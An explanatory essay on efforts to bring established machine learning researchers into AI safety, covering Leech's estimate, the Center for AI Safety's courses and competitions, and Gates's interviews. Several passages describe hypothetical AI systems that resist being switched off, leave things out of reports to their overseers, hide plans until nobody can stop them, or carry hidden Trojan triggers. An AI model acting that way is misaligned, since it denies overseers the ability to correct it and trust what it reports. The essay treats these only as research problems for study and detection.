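# Bringing established machine learning researchers into AI safety

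## Background, and the argument over academic research up to 2020

AI safety is research that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from systems far more capable than today's. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Many AI safety researchers took up the subject because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. They think a misaligned AGI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

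AI safety is a small and recent field. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Part of that growth came from public interest in AI, and part from field-building, which means enlarging or improving a research field by recruiting, teaching, funding or convening people, rather than doing the research itself. The EA Forum's *Field-building* defines the term to include both developing a new field and influencing an existing one. In AI safety, these two activities correspond to two sources of new researchers.

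### Students and established researchers

Most people trying to build the AI safety field have looked for students. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, gave AI safety many of its early recruits and much of its money, and its university groups were a natural place to find more. A typical recruit joins a campus group, takes an introductory course and then wins a place on a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and by 80,000 Hours' count nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Many would have got there anyway, so the courses' counterfactual effect, meaning the difference they made, is smaller than that count. If they made each of the 1,000 only about 10% more likely to enter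 the field, a figure nobody has measured, BlueDot can take credit for about 100 careers.

The other route is to recruit scientists who already publish in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Field-builders have to persuade these scientists to change topic.

The history of other fields offers some support for each. Muehlhauser (2017) studied the growth of young fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was then deciding how to fund research on AI risk. Bioethics grew up outside medicine. American doctors neglected medical ethics in the 1960s, theologians and philosophers took it up full time, and when government commissions and courts wanted experts over the next two decades, they turned to the newcomers. By contrast, advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology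 courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged the cryobiologists and chemists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks it plausible that the resulting hostility stunted both fields. His study of bioethics was fairly thorough but the other two were quick and impressionistic, so they are weak evidence against antagonising neighbouring fields. Their warning still fits AI safety better than the bioethics story does, because ML researchers have never neglected AI in the way that doctors neglected ethics.

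### How academic machine learning works

Academic ML researchers publish more at conferences than in journals. They submit papers to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading general conferences, where other researchers review them without pay. A record of accepted papers counts heavily towards jobs, promotion and grants. Most authors also post a preprint, a public copy released without waiting for review. Papers commonly report results on a benchmark, a shared task with a score, which lets reviewers compare a new method with older ones. A problem that nobody has made measurable is therefore harder to publish on. *The role of academia in AI safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests that vaguely defined problems may keep away excellent researchers who already believe AI safety is important.

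Professors win grants, spend much of the money on doctoral students, and steer what those students work on for several years. They also teach, review and help choose new professors. Persuading one professor can bring a whole research group into AI safety, and an established researcher has skills that a student needs years to acquire. Stuart Russell, an early example of a senior computer scientist contributing to the field, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Recruiting someone who was making AI systems more capable has the further benefit of taking a worker away from capabilities research.

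Established researchers are also harder to recruit. A second-year student who changes topic gives up little, whereas a professor has grants to honour, students halfway through their theses and a reputation in the old subject. For a long time, many researchers also considered AI safety disreputable. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Clumsy outreach may also do damage. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people can be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

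Safety researchers did little to close the gap with academia. Many published on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, but *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that academics mostly read papers that have at least appeared as preprints. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided ML conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write ML papers, or that they were too busy.

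### Leech's estimate

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (July 2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, estimated how much academia was already contributing. The usual case for working on AI safety relied on how few people did so. 80,000 Hours had estimated fewer than 100 in 2017, and Seb Farquhar, writing in 2018, had put the field's total funding at $9.09 million. Farquhar noted in a footnote that this total excluded anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Leech argued that the work of those excluded might matter as much as the work that was counted.

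Leech separated "EA safety", meaning work at dedicated institutes, in the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and by independent researchers, from everything else. Perhaps a third of this dedicated work took place at universities, and to avoid counting it twice he excluded it from the academic side. He then estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and asked what share of their work was relevant to safety. His formula for that share, SR, is

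SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, S is the share that goes into short-term safety (making existing systems safe), CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, the control of AGI. The first product counts researchers who set out to make systems more capable and help with safety on the way. The second counts those who work on the safety of present systems directly.

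Robustness shows why CS is above zero. A system that random noise can reliably break is unsafe and not very useful, so people with no interest in safety will try to fix it. Leech later borrowed another example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Suppose engineers train a house-cleaning robot with a hand-written reward for removing dust. The robot may throw out valuables because they are dusty, or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody will buy it until its makers find a better way to give it goals, which is an alignment problem. Garfinkel took this as good news about incentives. Leech was less sure, because techniques good enough for weak systems might be inadequate for strong ones and still speed up the development of strong systems.

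The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula and are not Leech's. If C = 0.8, S = 0.05, CS = 0.1 and SL = 0.1, then SR = (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.013, so out of 90,000 academics the equivalent of 1,170 are doing work relevant to long-term safety. Leech then valued adjacent academic work at 80% less than work aimed explicitly at AGI. He meant this discount to be harsh, and it allowed for paperwork, the pressure to publish quickly, conformity, and the habit of disclosing all results, even dangerous ones. In this example, the discount leaves the equivalent of 234 people.

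For comparison, Leech knew of 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full time, and a survey of the 2019 literature listed about 110 researchers, most of them in or near EA. On the illustrative numbers, academia contributes about twice as much as those 110 researchers. If SL is 0.01 instead of 0.1, academia's contribution falls from 234 to about 23, a fifth of theirs.

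SL has this power because it multiplies both terms, so the formula can be written as SL × (C × CS + S). It is also the hardest of the four quantities to check. Someone could estimate the others by reading and classifying a sample of papers, but SL depends on what will help control a kind of system that nobody had built. Leech called the claim that SL is above zero the weak form of the "mid-term safety hypothesis", according to which at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning AGI. He conceded that if short-term and long-term safety were separate classes of problem, the academic contribution would be close to zero.

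His best candidate for transfer was transparency, research that makes the inner workings of a trained system visible to people. It was fashionable in universities and a core part of six of the eleven alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. Even here the overlap is open to doubt. A later commenter, who was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics, estimated that over 90% of work on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how the models worked, and said that much of it aimed to raise users' trust. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which rated academic fields one by one, also gave some low scores for helpfulness: 1 out of 10 for robustness to unfamiliar data, and 3 for agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents and a speciality of the dedicated researchers. The article describes its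 scores as entirely subjective, but they do suggest that an SL well below 0.1 was a respectable opinion in fields where academics were numerous.

Leech acknowledged that his figures were weak, and in a later review of his own post he judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He also looked for the academic work that his argument implied should exist. He collected conference papers for a survey of the field, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, and reported finding some that safety researchers had undervalued, "but less than I hoped".

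### The objection that alignment needs focused attention

The most substantial reply came from Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, in the comments under *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it likelier that the discount should be much larger. Shlegeris argued that alignment probably requires people who concentrate on it, and that research with other aims will probably not help much with some of the core problems. Shlegeris guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. In Leech's terms, this guess implies a discount of about 96%. If 110 dedicated people did 70% of the work, the 1,170 academics in the example together did as much as 47 dedicated people would have, or about 4% each.

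Leech's own evidence partly supported Shlegeris. Leech had listed examples from two decades to show that universities produced relevant ideas, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from their behavior. He then said that two pieces of dedicated safety work, both from a survey covering only 2019, were more significant than anything on the list. Shlegeris observed that this was hard to reconcile with the claim that the two groups were about equally productive. Leech replied that he had not searched systematically, and that if even he could think of nine examples, there were probably many more.

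Another commenter gave formal methods as an example of how capable research can miss the problem. These are techniques for proving that a program meets a specification, and several universities were applying them to neural networks. A proof is only as useful as the specification, and nobody can yet write down in logic what it means for a system to be aligned, or even to recognise a kitten. Until somebody does that conceptual work, better proof techniques won't bring alignment any closer. The same commenter noted that mainstream research, even when it helps safety, often helps capabilities at least as much, a harm that Leech's formula doesn't include.

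Leech deliberately left three advantages of academia out of his calculation to keep it a lower bound. Universities have many more senior people who can train juniors, and the dedicated field badly lacked such people. The average academic can influence policy, hundreds of students and colleagues' attitudes towards alignment. Academics can also apply for government-scale funding. Shlegeris disputed the value of the supervisors, saying that most people doing safety research at universities had advisors without very smart thoughts about long-term alignment. His objection applies to supervisors as they were in 2020. The other two advantages require professors to care about alignment, but not to have good ideas about it.

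Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a different objection, that almost every cause benefits from adjacent research, as work on ageing benefits from biomedicine. He argued that counting such help makes AI safety look less neglected in absolute terms but does not necessarily lower its priority relative to other causes. Leech accepted this but thought the absolute level still mattered for planning, because safety researchers needed to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" was coming. He expected one, having found junior academics much more favourable to alignment than their seniors, though he noted that famous AI researchers' support was often only verbal. He added that anyone who expected AGI very soon should not spend the remaining time advancing an academic career.

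The most useful comment for field-builders came from Vojta Kovařík, who asked how much less useful a piece of research becomes when its author does not know that AI might pose an existential risk. Kovařík could not rule out a loss as small as 10% or as large as 98%. In the example above, a 10% discount would leave 1,053 people and a 98% discount would leave 23. Leech had hoped that the overlap terms already covered the difference between trying to solve a problem and solving it by accident, but admitted that they might not. Kovařík concluded that if the loss is close to 98%, academics who work on neighbouring problems without the right aim are a large unused resource, and giving them that aim would bring huge gains. Shlegeris's objection applies to researchers who are trying to do something else, so it is much weaker for those who have been persuaded to work on AI safety.

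## Hendrycks's case and the Center for AI Safety's programmes, 2021 to 2022

In Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts from 2022, Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and his collaborator Thomas Woodside proposed a way to bring academics into AI safety. They would give ML researchers safety problems to solve in the usual way and leave most of the argument about existential risk until later. Hendrycks had gone into AI to reduce that risk. As an undergraduate, he had spent a week on ordinary capabilities research and created GELU, a component that BERT and many later language models used. That sort of record mattered to the plan because he and Woodside thought leading researchers ignored warnings from people who had contributed little to ML.

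### The argument for recruiting from machine learning

The two began with the ML community's record. Its researchers had taught computers to colour old photographs, predict how proteins fold and play poker better than any human, all despite an erratic review process. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected from random decisions.

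Hendrycks and Woodside thought the field succeeded anyway because its researchers turn a vague goal into a score and then compete to raise it. Even a small gain shows up in the score, so gains accumulate. The score does not have to capture the whole problem. The researchers who spent years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were not particularly interested in classifying those photographs, but methods that did well on ImageNet tended to do well elsewhere. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted similar scores for safety.

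One of Hendrycks and Woodside's own examples shows that having a score is not always enough to solve a problem. Academics had worked for years on adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it, and had ways to measure it. Yet Hendrycks and Woodside reported that no model was as robust as a person even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits. Other problems had no score. They wanted AI systems that could do original moral philosophy, to help people correct mistakes in their values, but found nobody working on this. The ML community's past success gives little reason to expect progress there until somebody works out what to measure.

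Their next argument was that datasets and trained students can remain useful after methods change. BERT made almost all earlier techniques for processing language obsolete, and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had done the same to computer vision a few years before. Somebody who worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that was still useful in 2022, but they could have built a lasting dataset or trained students. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, many more professors would have been available in 2022 to recruit the next generation.

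Hendrycks and Woodside also thought a small number of researchers mattered far more than the rest. They counted citations for 26,381 people who had been first author of at least one paper at a leading conference between 2016 and 2020. The top 1% received 35.5% of the citations to such papers, and the top 0.1% received 13.6%. Some of this is luck, because an early success brings better students, more money and more readers. To see how far success lasted, they took people who had published their first such paper in 2015 and compared citations to their papers from 2016 and 2017 with citations to their papers from 2018 to 2020. The correlation, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.55, so earlier citations account for only about 30% of the variation in later citations, and part of that 30% must itself come from accumulated advantage.

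The concentration mattered because experiments on the most advanced systems were becoming very expensive, so a few people would decide which experiments to run. Most leading researchers were unsympathetic to safety, and Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that money would change the researchers' minds. People like Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had stayed at a university when companies would have paid him more, choose problems that interest them.

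This part of the plan is in some tension with what the two said about changes of method. They observed that most of the leading ML researchers of earlier years lost their lead when deep learning arrived, because their skill in statistics and optimisation was of little help with it. They warned against expecting someone who excels in one area to excel in another. An eminent researcher recruited to AI safety might therefore do only ordinary work there. The plan reduces this risk by keeping the new work close to the old. For example, someone who can build a good image classifier already has most of the skills needed to make one more robust.

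Their last argument concerned safety culture, the general attitude to safety in a field or organisation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised many industries on dangerous technologies, considers it the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. Hendrycks and Woodside thought it was poor in ML, and said many researchers rolled their eyes when asked about alignment. They cited no survey, though Vael Gates was interviewing AI researchers about risk in the same year. They expected that anyone who went straight to existential risk would lose standing and might do harm. They thought researchers first needed interesting, well-defined tasks and the money to do them, and that safety could become a norm of the field only later. They admitted that nobody could run a trial to measure how much a better culture reduces existential risk, so they relied on the experience of other industries.

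### Leaving out existential risk

Hendrycks had already tried this approach with three colleagues from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined ML safety as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme events. They divided it into four areas:

- **Robustness:** building systems that withstand attacks and unusual events.
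- **Monitoring:** detecting hazards, for example by noticing strange inputs or finding functions hidden inside a model.
- **Alignment:** giving systems goals that represent human values, and getting them to pursue those goals safely.
- **External safety**, which Hendrycks later called systemic safety: using ML to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by institutions.

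"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) gave reasons for safety research that engineers would accept. One was that about 75% of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development. Another was that competition tempts companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with its 737 MAX planes, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. For each problem, the paper listed projects that a research group could take up.

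Hendrycks and Woodside later explained that many of the academics they were addressing would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The fifth post of their series covers most of the same problems with that discussion restored. The 2021 paper mentions power-seeking only briefly, as an unintended goal that researchers could try to detect. The post treats it as a problem in its own right, because misaligned systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. The paper presents honesty as a way to help people monitor a system, and the post adds that it protects against a system that conceals its plans until nobody can stop it. Hendrycks put his name to both versions, so any academic who was curious about his motives could find them.

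This choice lets researchers accept a problem without accepting the reason for it, but they then have no reason to stay with the part of the problem that matters. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves warned that research with only an indirect link to existential risk could drift off course, especially if the people doing it did not share the original goal. They thought that even people who had started with that goal might come to care about a substitute. They proposed that people who do worry about existential risk continue to maintain the field and award its grants.

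Research on adversarial robustness had already drifted away from realistic attacks. Most academics studied attacks in which the altered input x′ has to stay within a small distance ε of the original x, or ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. In an image, this usually means changes too slight for a person to notice. The restriction makes the problem easy to state and score, but Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that real attackers don't have to obey it. A malware author, for example, only has to get a program past the detector, and the program need not resemble a harmless one.

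In 2020 Kovařík had asked how much usefulness research loses when its author does not know about existential risk. Under Hendrycks's plan, somebody who does know about it picks the first problem, so the loss should be small at first. It will grow as researchers choose their own follow-up problems, unless somebody keeps redirecting them with new benchmarks, prizes and grants.

### Capabilities externalities

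Recruiting many researchers brings another danger, because safety research can have capabilities externalities, side effects that make AI systems more capable in general. A few specialists might be trusted to judge when the safety benefit justifies such a side effect, but thousands of academics who gain prestige from better performance might not be. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore proposed a rule of minimal capabilities externalities. They argued that safety researchers should leave general abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning to others, and should show with measurements that their methods do not improve them.

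Anomaly detection, in which a system must notice inputs unlike its training data, shows how the rule works. Classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can raise a safety score just by building a better classifier. But on the trend that Hendrycks and Woodside plotted, even a perfectly accurate classifier would reach an AUROC of only about 88%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal input.) They wanted methods that beat the trend. In an invented example, each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of AUROC. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of AUROC only follows that trend. One that adds two points of AUROC without changing accuracy beats it, making systems safer at a given level of capability.

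Paul Christiano thought the rule was a mistake. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of the kinds they prefer. He and Hendrycks argued about the rule on LessWrong in early 2023, in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in the interview that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing". Christiano did not accept that making AI more capable makes it safer, but he thought that refusing all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to alignment in return for small delays.

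Christiano suggested weighing the two effects by valuing research at its safety progress minus X times the amount by which it speeds up AI. He preferred ten units of safety with one of capabilities to one unit of safety with none. Under his formula, this preference is correct if X is below 9, because 10 − X is then greater than 1. He guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even at 1%, ten years of progress would arrive only about five weeks early.

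Hendrycks agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities was what ultimately mattered, but he did not trust researchers to judge it case by case. He thought competition and wishful thinking would lead them to approve too much, and that the problem would get worse as the field grew. His example was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI's alignment team had trained with RLHF to follow instructions. He believed it had considerably hastened ChatGPT and drawn billions of dollars into the race for AGI. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT, free to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention.

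The size of RLHF's effect on AI progress is hard to establish. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A commenter on the post thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano replied that the public had been underestimating language models and would soon have realised this anyway.

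Another reply, *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, argues that small accelerations compound into large ones. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected that this is false for the exponential curve the article uses. If capabilities grow as C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ, a discovery that raises them by 1% makes every later level arrive ln(1.01)/k sooner. If capabilities double each year, this is about five days, however early the discovery comes. An early acceleration could matter more if growth is faster than exponential, or if a striking product attracts investors who would otherwise have stayed away, as Hendrycks thought ChatGPT had done.

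The rule is also narrower than Christiano's first objection suggested. He noted that unreliability stops companies from using AI, so any successful work on robustness makes AI products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that his rule covers general capabilities, which researchers can measure, and not commercial value. Work on adversarial robustness easily meets the rule, since it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. RLHF would often break it, because people prefer the outputs of smarter models. An academic who followed the rule would therefore have avoided a method that became a standard part of training language models, which is a large loss if Christiano is right about the size of the harm.

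### The course

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, released Introduction to ML Safety, a free online course he had spent eight months developing. He intended it for people who already knew some ML, including working researchers and undergraduates who wanted to begin research, and hoped that professors would teach it. The best-known alternative was AGI Safety Fundamentals, Richard Ngo's conceptual introduction, which hundreds of people had taken. Hendrycks's course covered experimental research and had lectures, readings and assignments, like an ordinary university course. He also did not assume that students were unusually open to the idea of existential risk.

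The course has seven parts. It starts with a review of deep learning and continues with hazard analysis, the methods that engineers in other industries use to study accidents. Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety follow, and existential risk comes last. Most parts have written exercises, and several also have programming. In the monitoring part, for example, students write one program to detect anomalies and another to detect Trojans, harmful functions that an attacker has hidden in a model. At the end, students write a reflection evaluating the arguments for themselves. Students on ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme, were the first to try the course, and its organisers planned to run a version at some universities that autumn.

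An engineer from the oil and gas industry reviewed the course a month after its release, in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. He liked its use of real safety engineering but found the boundaries between the four areas vague, and doubted that techniques for image classifiers would help align AGI. Woodside, who had helped make the course, shared this doubt but thought the classifiers could offer insight into robustness in general. The reviewer also suspected that adversarial robustness was really capabilities research, but Woodside corrected him, pointing out that robust models tend to be less accurate. The reviewer had no experience of ML, so his reaction is weak evidence of how ML researchers would receive the course.

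His complaint about the final part deserves more weight, because it required no technical knowledge. He had expected a thorough explanation of how present-day ML might lead to an existential catastrophe, but found brief arguments and the opinions of famous people. A commenter explained that the course was for both people who already worried about existential risk and people who cared only about the technical content, and that too much emphasis on risk might drive the second group away. The reviewer thought it would be better to drop the subject than to treat it so thinly. Woodside said the section was unfinished, and the commenter understood that Hendrycks planned to add more arguments. In the version the reviewer took, a student could learn to build an anomaly detector without meeting a strong argument for why it might matter to human survival, and the drift that Hendrycks and Woodside feared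 could begin that way.

### Conferences, competitions and later programmes

CAIS also ran events at conferences that ML researchers already attended. At NeurIPS in 2022 it held a workshop on ML safety, a social event and a competition, and it later tried to estimate their value. The workshop brought together researchers from several fields. By then Hendrycks believed that careful discussion of existential risk was becoming possible in mainstream ML, and he had designed a short risk analysis that authors could attach to their papers. The workshop offered awards for these analyses, which gave researchers who had come for the technical work a reason to think about existential risk.

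The competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, took up a proposal from the 2021 paper. Hendrycks and colleagues had described a face recognition system that controls the entrance to a building and works normally, except that it admits an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewellery. They suggested a contest in which researchers would play both attackers and auditors. CAIS used the competition to find out how hard it is to detect a hidden function that an attacker has tried to conceal. A solution might also help with the more distant worry that a misaligned model could behave well until it had a chance to misbehave.

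In the same year CAIS offered three prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference, for work on attacks that go beyond tiny changes to an image. Robustness research had come to neglect these attacks, and CAIS was trying to correct this by paying academics to study them.

The caution in 2021 about discussing existential risk did not last long. In 2023 CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk, an open letter about the danger of extinction from AI, and hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed it.

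By December 2025 CAIS listed the workshop and both competitions among its past projects. It offered established researchers free use of a computing cluster, as well as SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. SafeBench follows directly from the argument that ML researchers make progress once they have a score. Much of the rest was for newcomers. The ML safety course was still available, along with a version that added discussion groups, mentors and a small stipend. Students who found a research mentor could apply for a $2,000 scholarship. A newer textbook and course, AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, required no technical background.

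CAIS was also collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of what AI systems know and can work out. The project is harder to reconcile with the rule on externalities. If a good benchmark speeds up progress on whatever it measures, a benchmark of general ability should speed up capabilities. The best defence is that people will struggle to make a system safe if they do not know what it can do, a point Hendrycks and Woodside also made in 2022.

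## Gates's interviews and Arkose, 2022 to 2025

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks from advanced systems. The interviews provided the evidence on researchers' attitudes that Hendrycks and Woodside had lacked. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that used similar conversations to recruit researchers into AI safety.

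### The interviews

Gates drew 92 of the interviewees at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. The other five came from outside recommendations and, as Gates (2022) noted in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, had thought about alignment an unusual amount. Each interview was a paid video call of 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation offered money for a conversation about AI and did not mention safety, so it did not appeal only to people already concerned about safety. Even so, Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought those who did were mostly friendly people who had time to spare or wanted the money.

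The interviewees were also mostly young, with an average age of about 31. Of the 97, 38 were doctoral students, ten were assistant professors, and only three were full professors. The median h-index was 8, so a typical interviewee had eight papers with at least eight citations each. The interviews are therefore better evidence about junior researchers than about the established ones Hendrycks most wanted to reach.

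Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Engineers struggle to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so the machine may end up pursuing something else. The second argument concerned instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something as a means to a goal. Even without a survival instinct, a highly intelligent system will have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or limiting it, because it cannot reach its goal if they do. If the AI chief executive needs approval for its plans based on a one-page memo, it can get approval more often by leaving things out.

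Fifty-five researchers called the alignment argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. For the instrumental incentives argument, the split was 55 to 36. These totals overstate how convinced the researchers were, because Gates counted anyone who ever agreed, including those who disagreed at another point. Fifty-eight people rejected the alignment argument at some point, so at least 18 both accepted and rejected it, and at most 37 accepted it throughout.

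Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of alignment, so unfamiliarity was not a major obstacle to agreement.

Some of those who disagreed expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, as in Garfinkel's example of the cleaning robot. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that developers would not choose such a dangerous objective. Many trusted developers to test a system and catch its faults before release. The argument about instrumental incentives is partly a reply to this last objection, because a system that withholds information from its overseers might also pass their tests. Interviewees mainly responded that designers would avoid creating such incentives, or that people or other AI systems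 would monitor the system. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse of AI than about misalignment.

Gates also asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs. In early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, 73 people said at some point that this would happen. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% after more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range; some people gave more than one answer. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little.

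Those answers mattered for recruitment because people who thought AGI would never arrive seldom accepted either argument. Their minds were not always made up, though, since nine of the thirty people who said at some point that AGI would not happen also gave a date for it. Gates checked four of these nine cases, and in each the person gave the date after saying AGI would not happen.

### Interest in alignment research, and the follow-up

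Researchers who accept an argument may still not change their research topic. Gates recorded answers from 55 people on whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three already did. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. This fits Hendrycks's view that researchers need concrete tasks first. Those who declined had other priorities or skills, thought somebody else should work on the problem, or wanted to see examples of the risks in existing systems.

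The 13 are 24% of those who answered, but that figure overstates interest in the whole group because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, to avoid frustrating them. If everyone without a recorded answer is counted as a no, the share falls to 13%.

Agreement with the alignment argument did little to predict interest in working on alignment. Among the fifty people who answered both questions, 68% of those who had accepted the argument did not want to work on alignment, compared with 69% of those who had not. The 69% is probably a little low, because Gates asked only about a third of the people who rejected the argument whether they wanted to work on alignment, presumably the more receptive ones.

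In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action at work.

It is hard to know how much of this the interviews caused. There was no comparison group, and people were reporting on themselves to someone who had paid them and whom many had evidently liked. AI was also in the news that spring, when OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2, and some researchers might have changed their views anyway. The question about beliefs did not ask which way they had changed, so someone who became more confident that alignment was not a problem could truthfully have answered yes. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely than the others to report a lasting effect.

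The question about action is more informative, although a "new action" could be anything from starting a project to mentioning the subject to a colleague. None of the 12 people who acted had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview; they had either said no or given no recorded answer. Thirteen people had expressed interest, and none of the 11 who answered the question about action had done anything new. With such small numbers this could be chance, but it suggests that polite interest at the end of a call is weak evidence that someone will act.

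The way answers were labelled also weakens the figures from the interviews themselves. One person, who was not the interviewer, did most of the labelling ("valid", "interested" and so on). This person worked unblinded, so their impression of the speaker could influence the label. Gates corrected some labels but did not check them all. The follow-up answers do not have this problem because they were a plain yes or no.

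### Predicting interest, and choosing what to show researchers

Gates then looked for traits that would help field-builders decide whom to approach. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (the correlation between acceptance and rank number was −0.37, where a lower rank number is better). People who accepted both arguments also had a higher average h-index. These results are encouraging for a plan that depends on leading researchers, but Gates tested dozens of correlations without correcting for their number, so some will be due to chance. Specialists in reinforcement learning and statistical inference seemed more sympathetic than those in computer vision, though Gates described the data on subfields as chaotic and did not trust most of it.

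Nothing Gates knew about a person beforehand predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether the person said, during the interview, that they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, and they were much more likely than the others to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). This is some evidence that the follow-up answers were sincere, but people who like to please an interviewer might say yes both times.

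Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, had a less favourable impression of senior people. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) drew on 100 to 200 conversations, most of them with doctoral students and some very short. He found most people more open than he had expected, but more senior people dismissed the problem more quickly. He suggested this was because professors had built their status on other subjects, had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, and were listening to someone far junior to them. He and Gates each spoke to only a handful of professors, too few to settle how established researchers react.

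The two agreed more closely about what happens after a good conversation. Hobbhahn found that even people who accepted that AI safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound like AI safety, which he thought was understandable given the risk to a young academic's career. He stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worked on safety, then suggested safety topics close to the listener's own work. For someone in reinforcement learning, that might be inverse reinforcement learning. He considered these conversations worthwhile even if the listener never changed topic, because academics review one another's papers and influence funding decisions.

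Hobbhahn also learned not to open with existential risk. People took him more seriously if he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to control or interpret a neural network, and they were more likely to respect a paper than a blog post.

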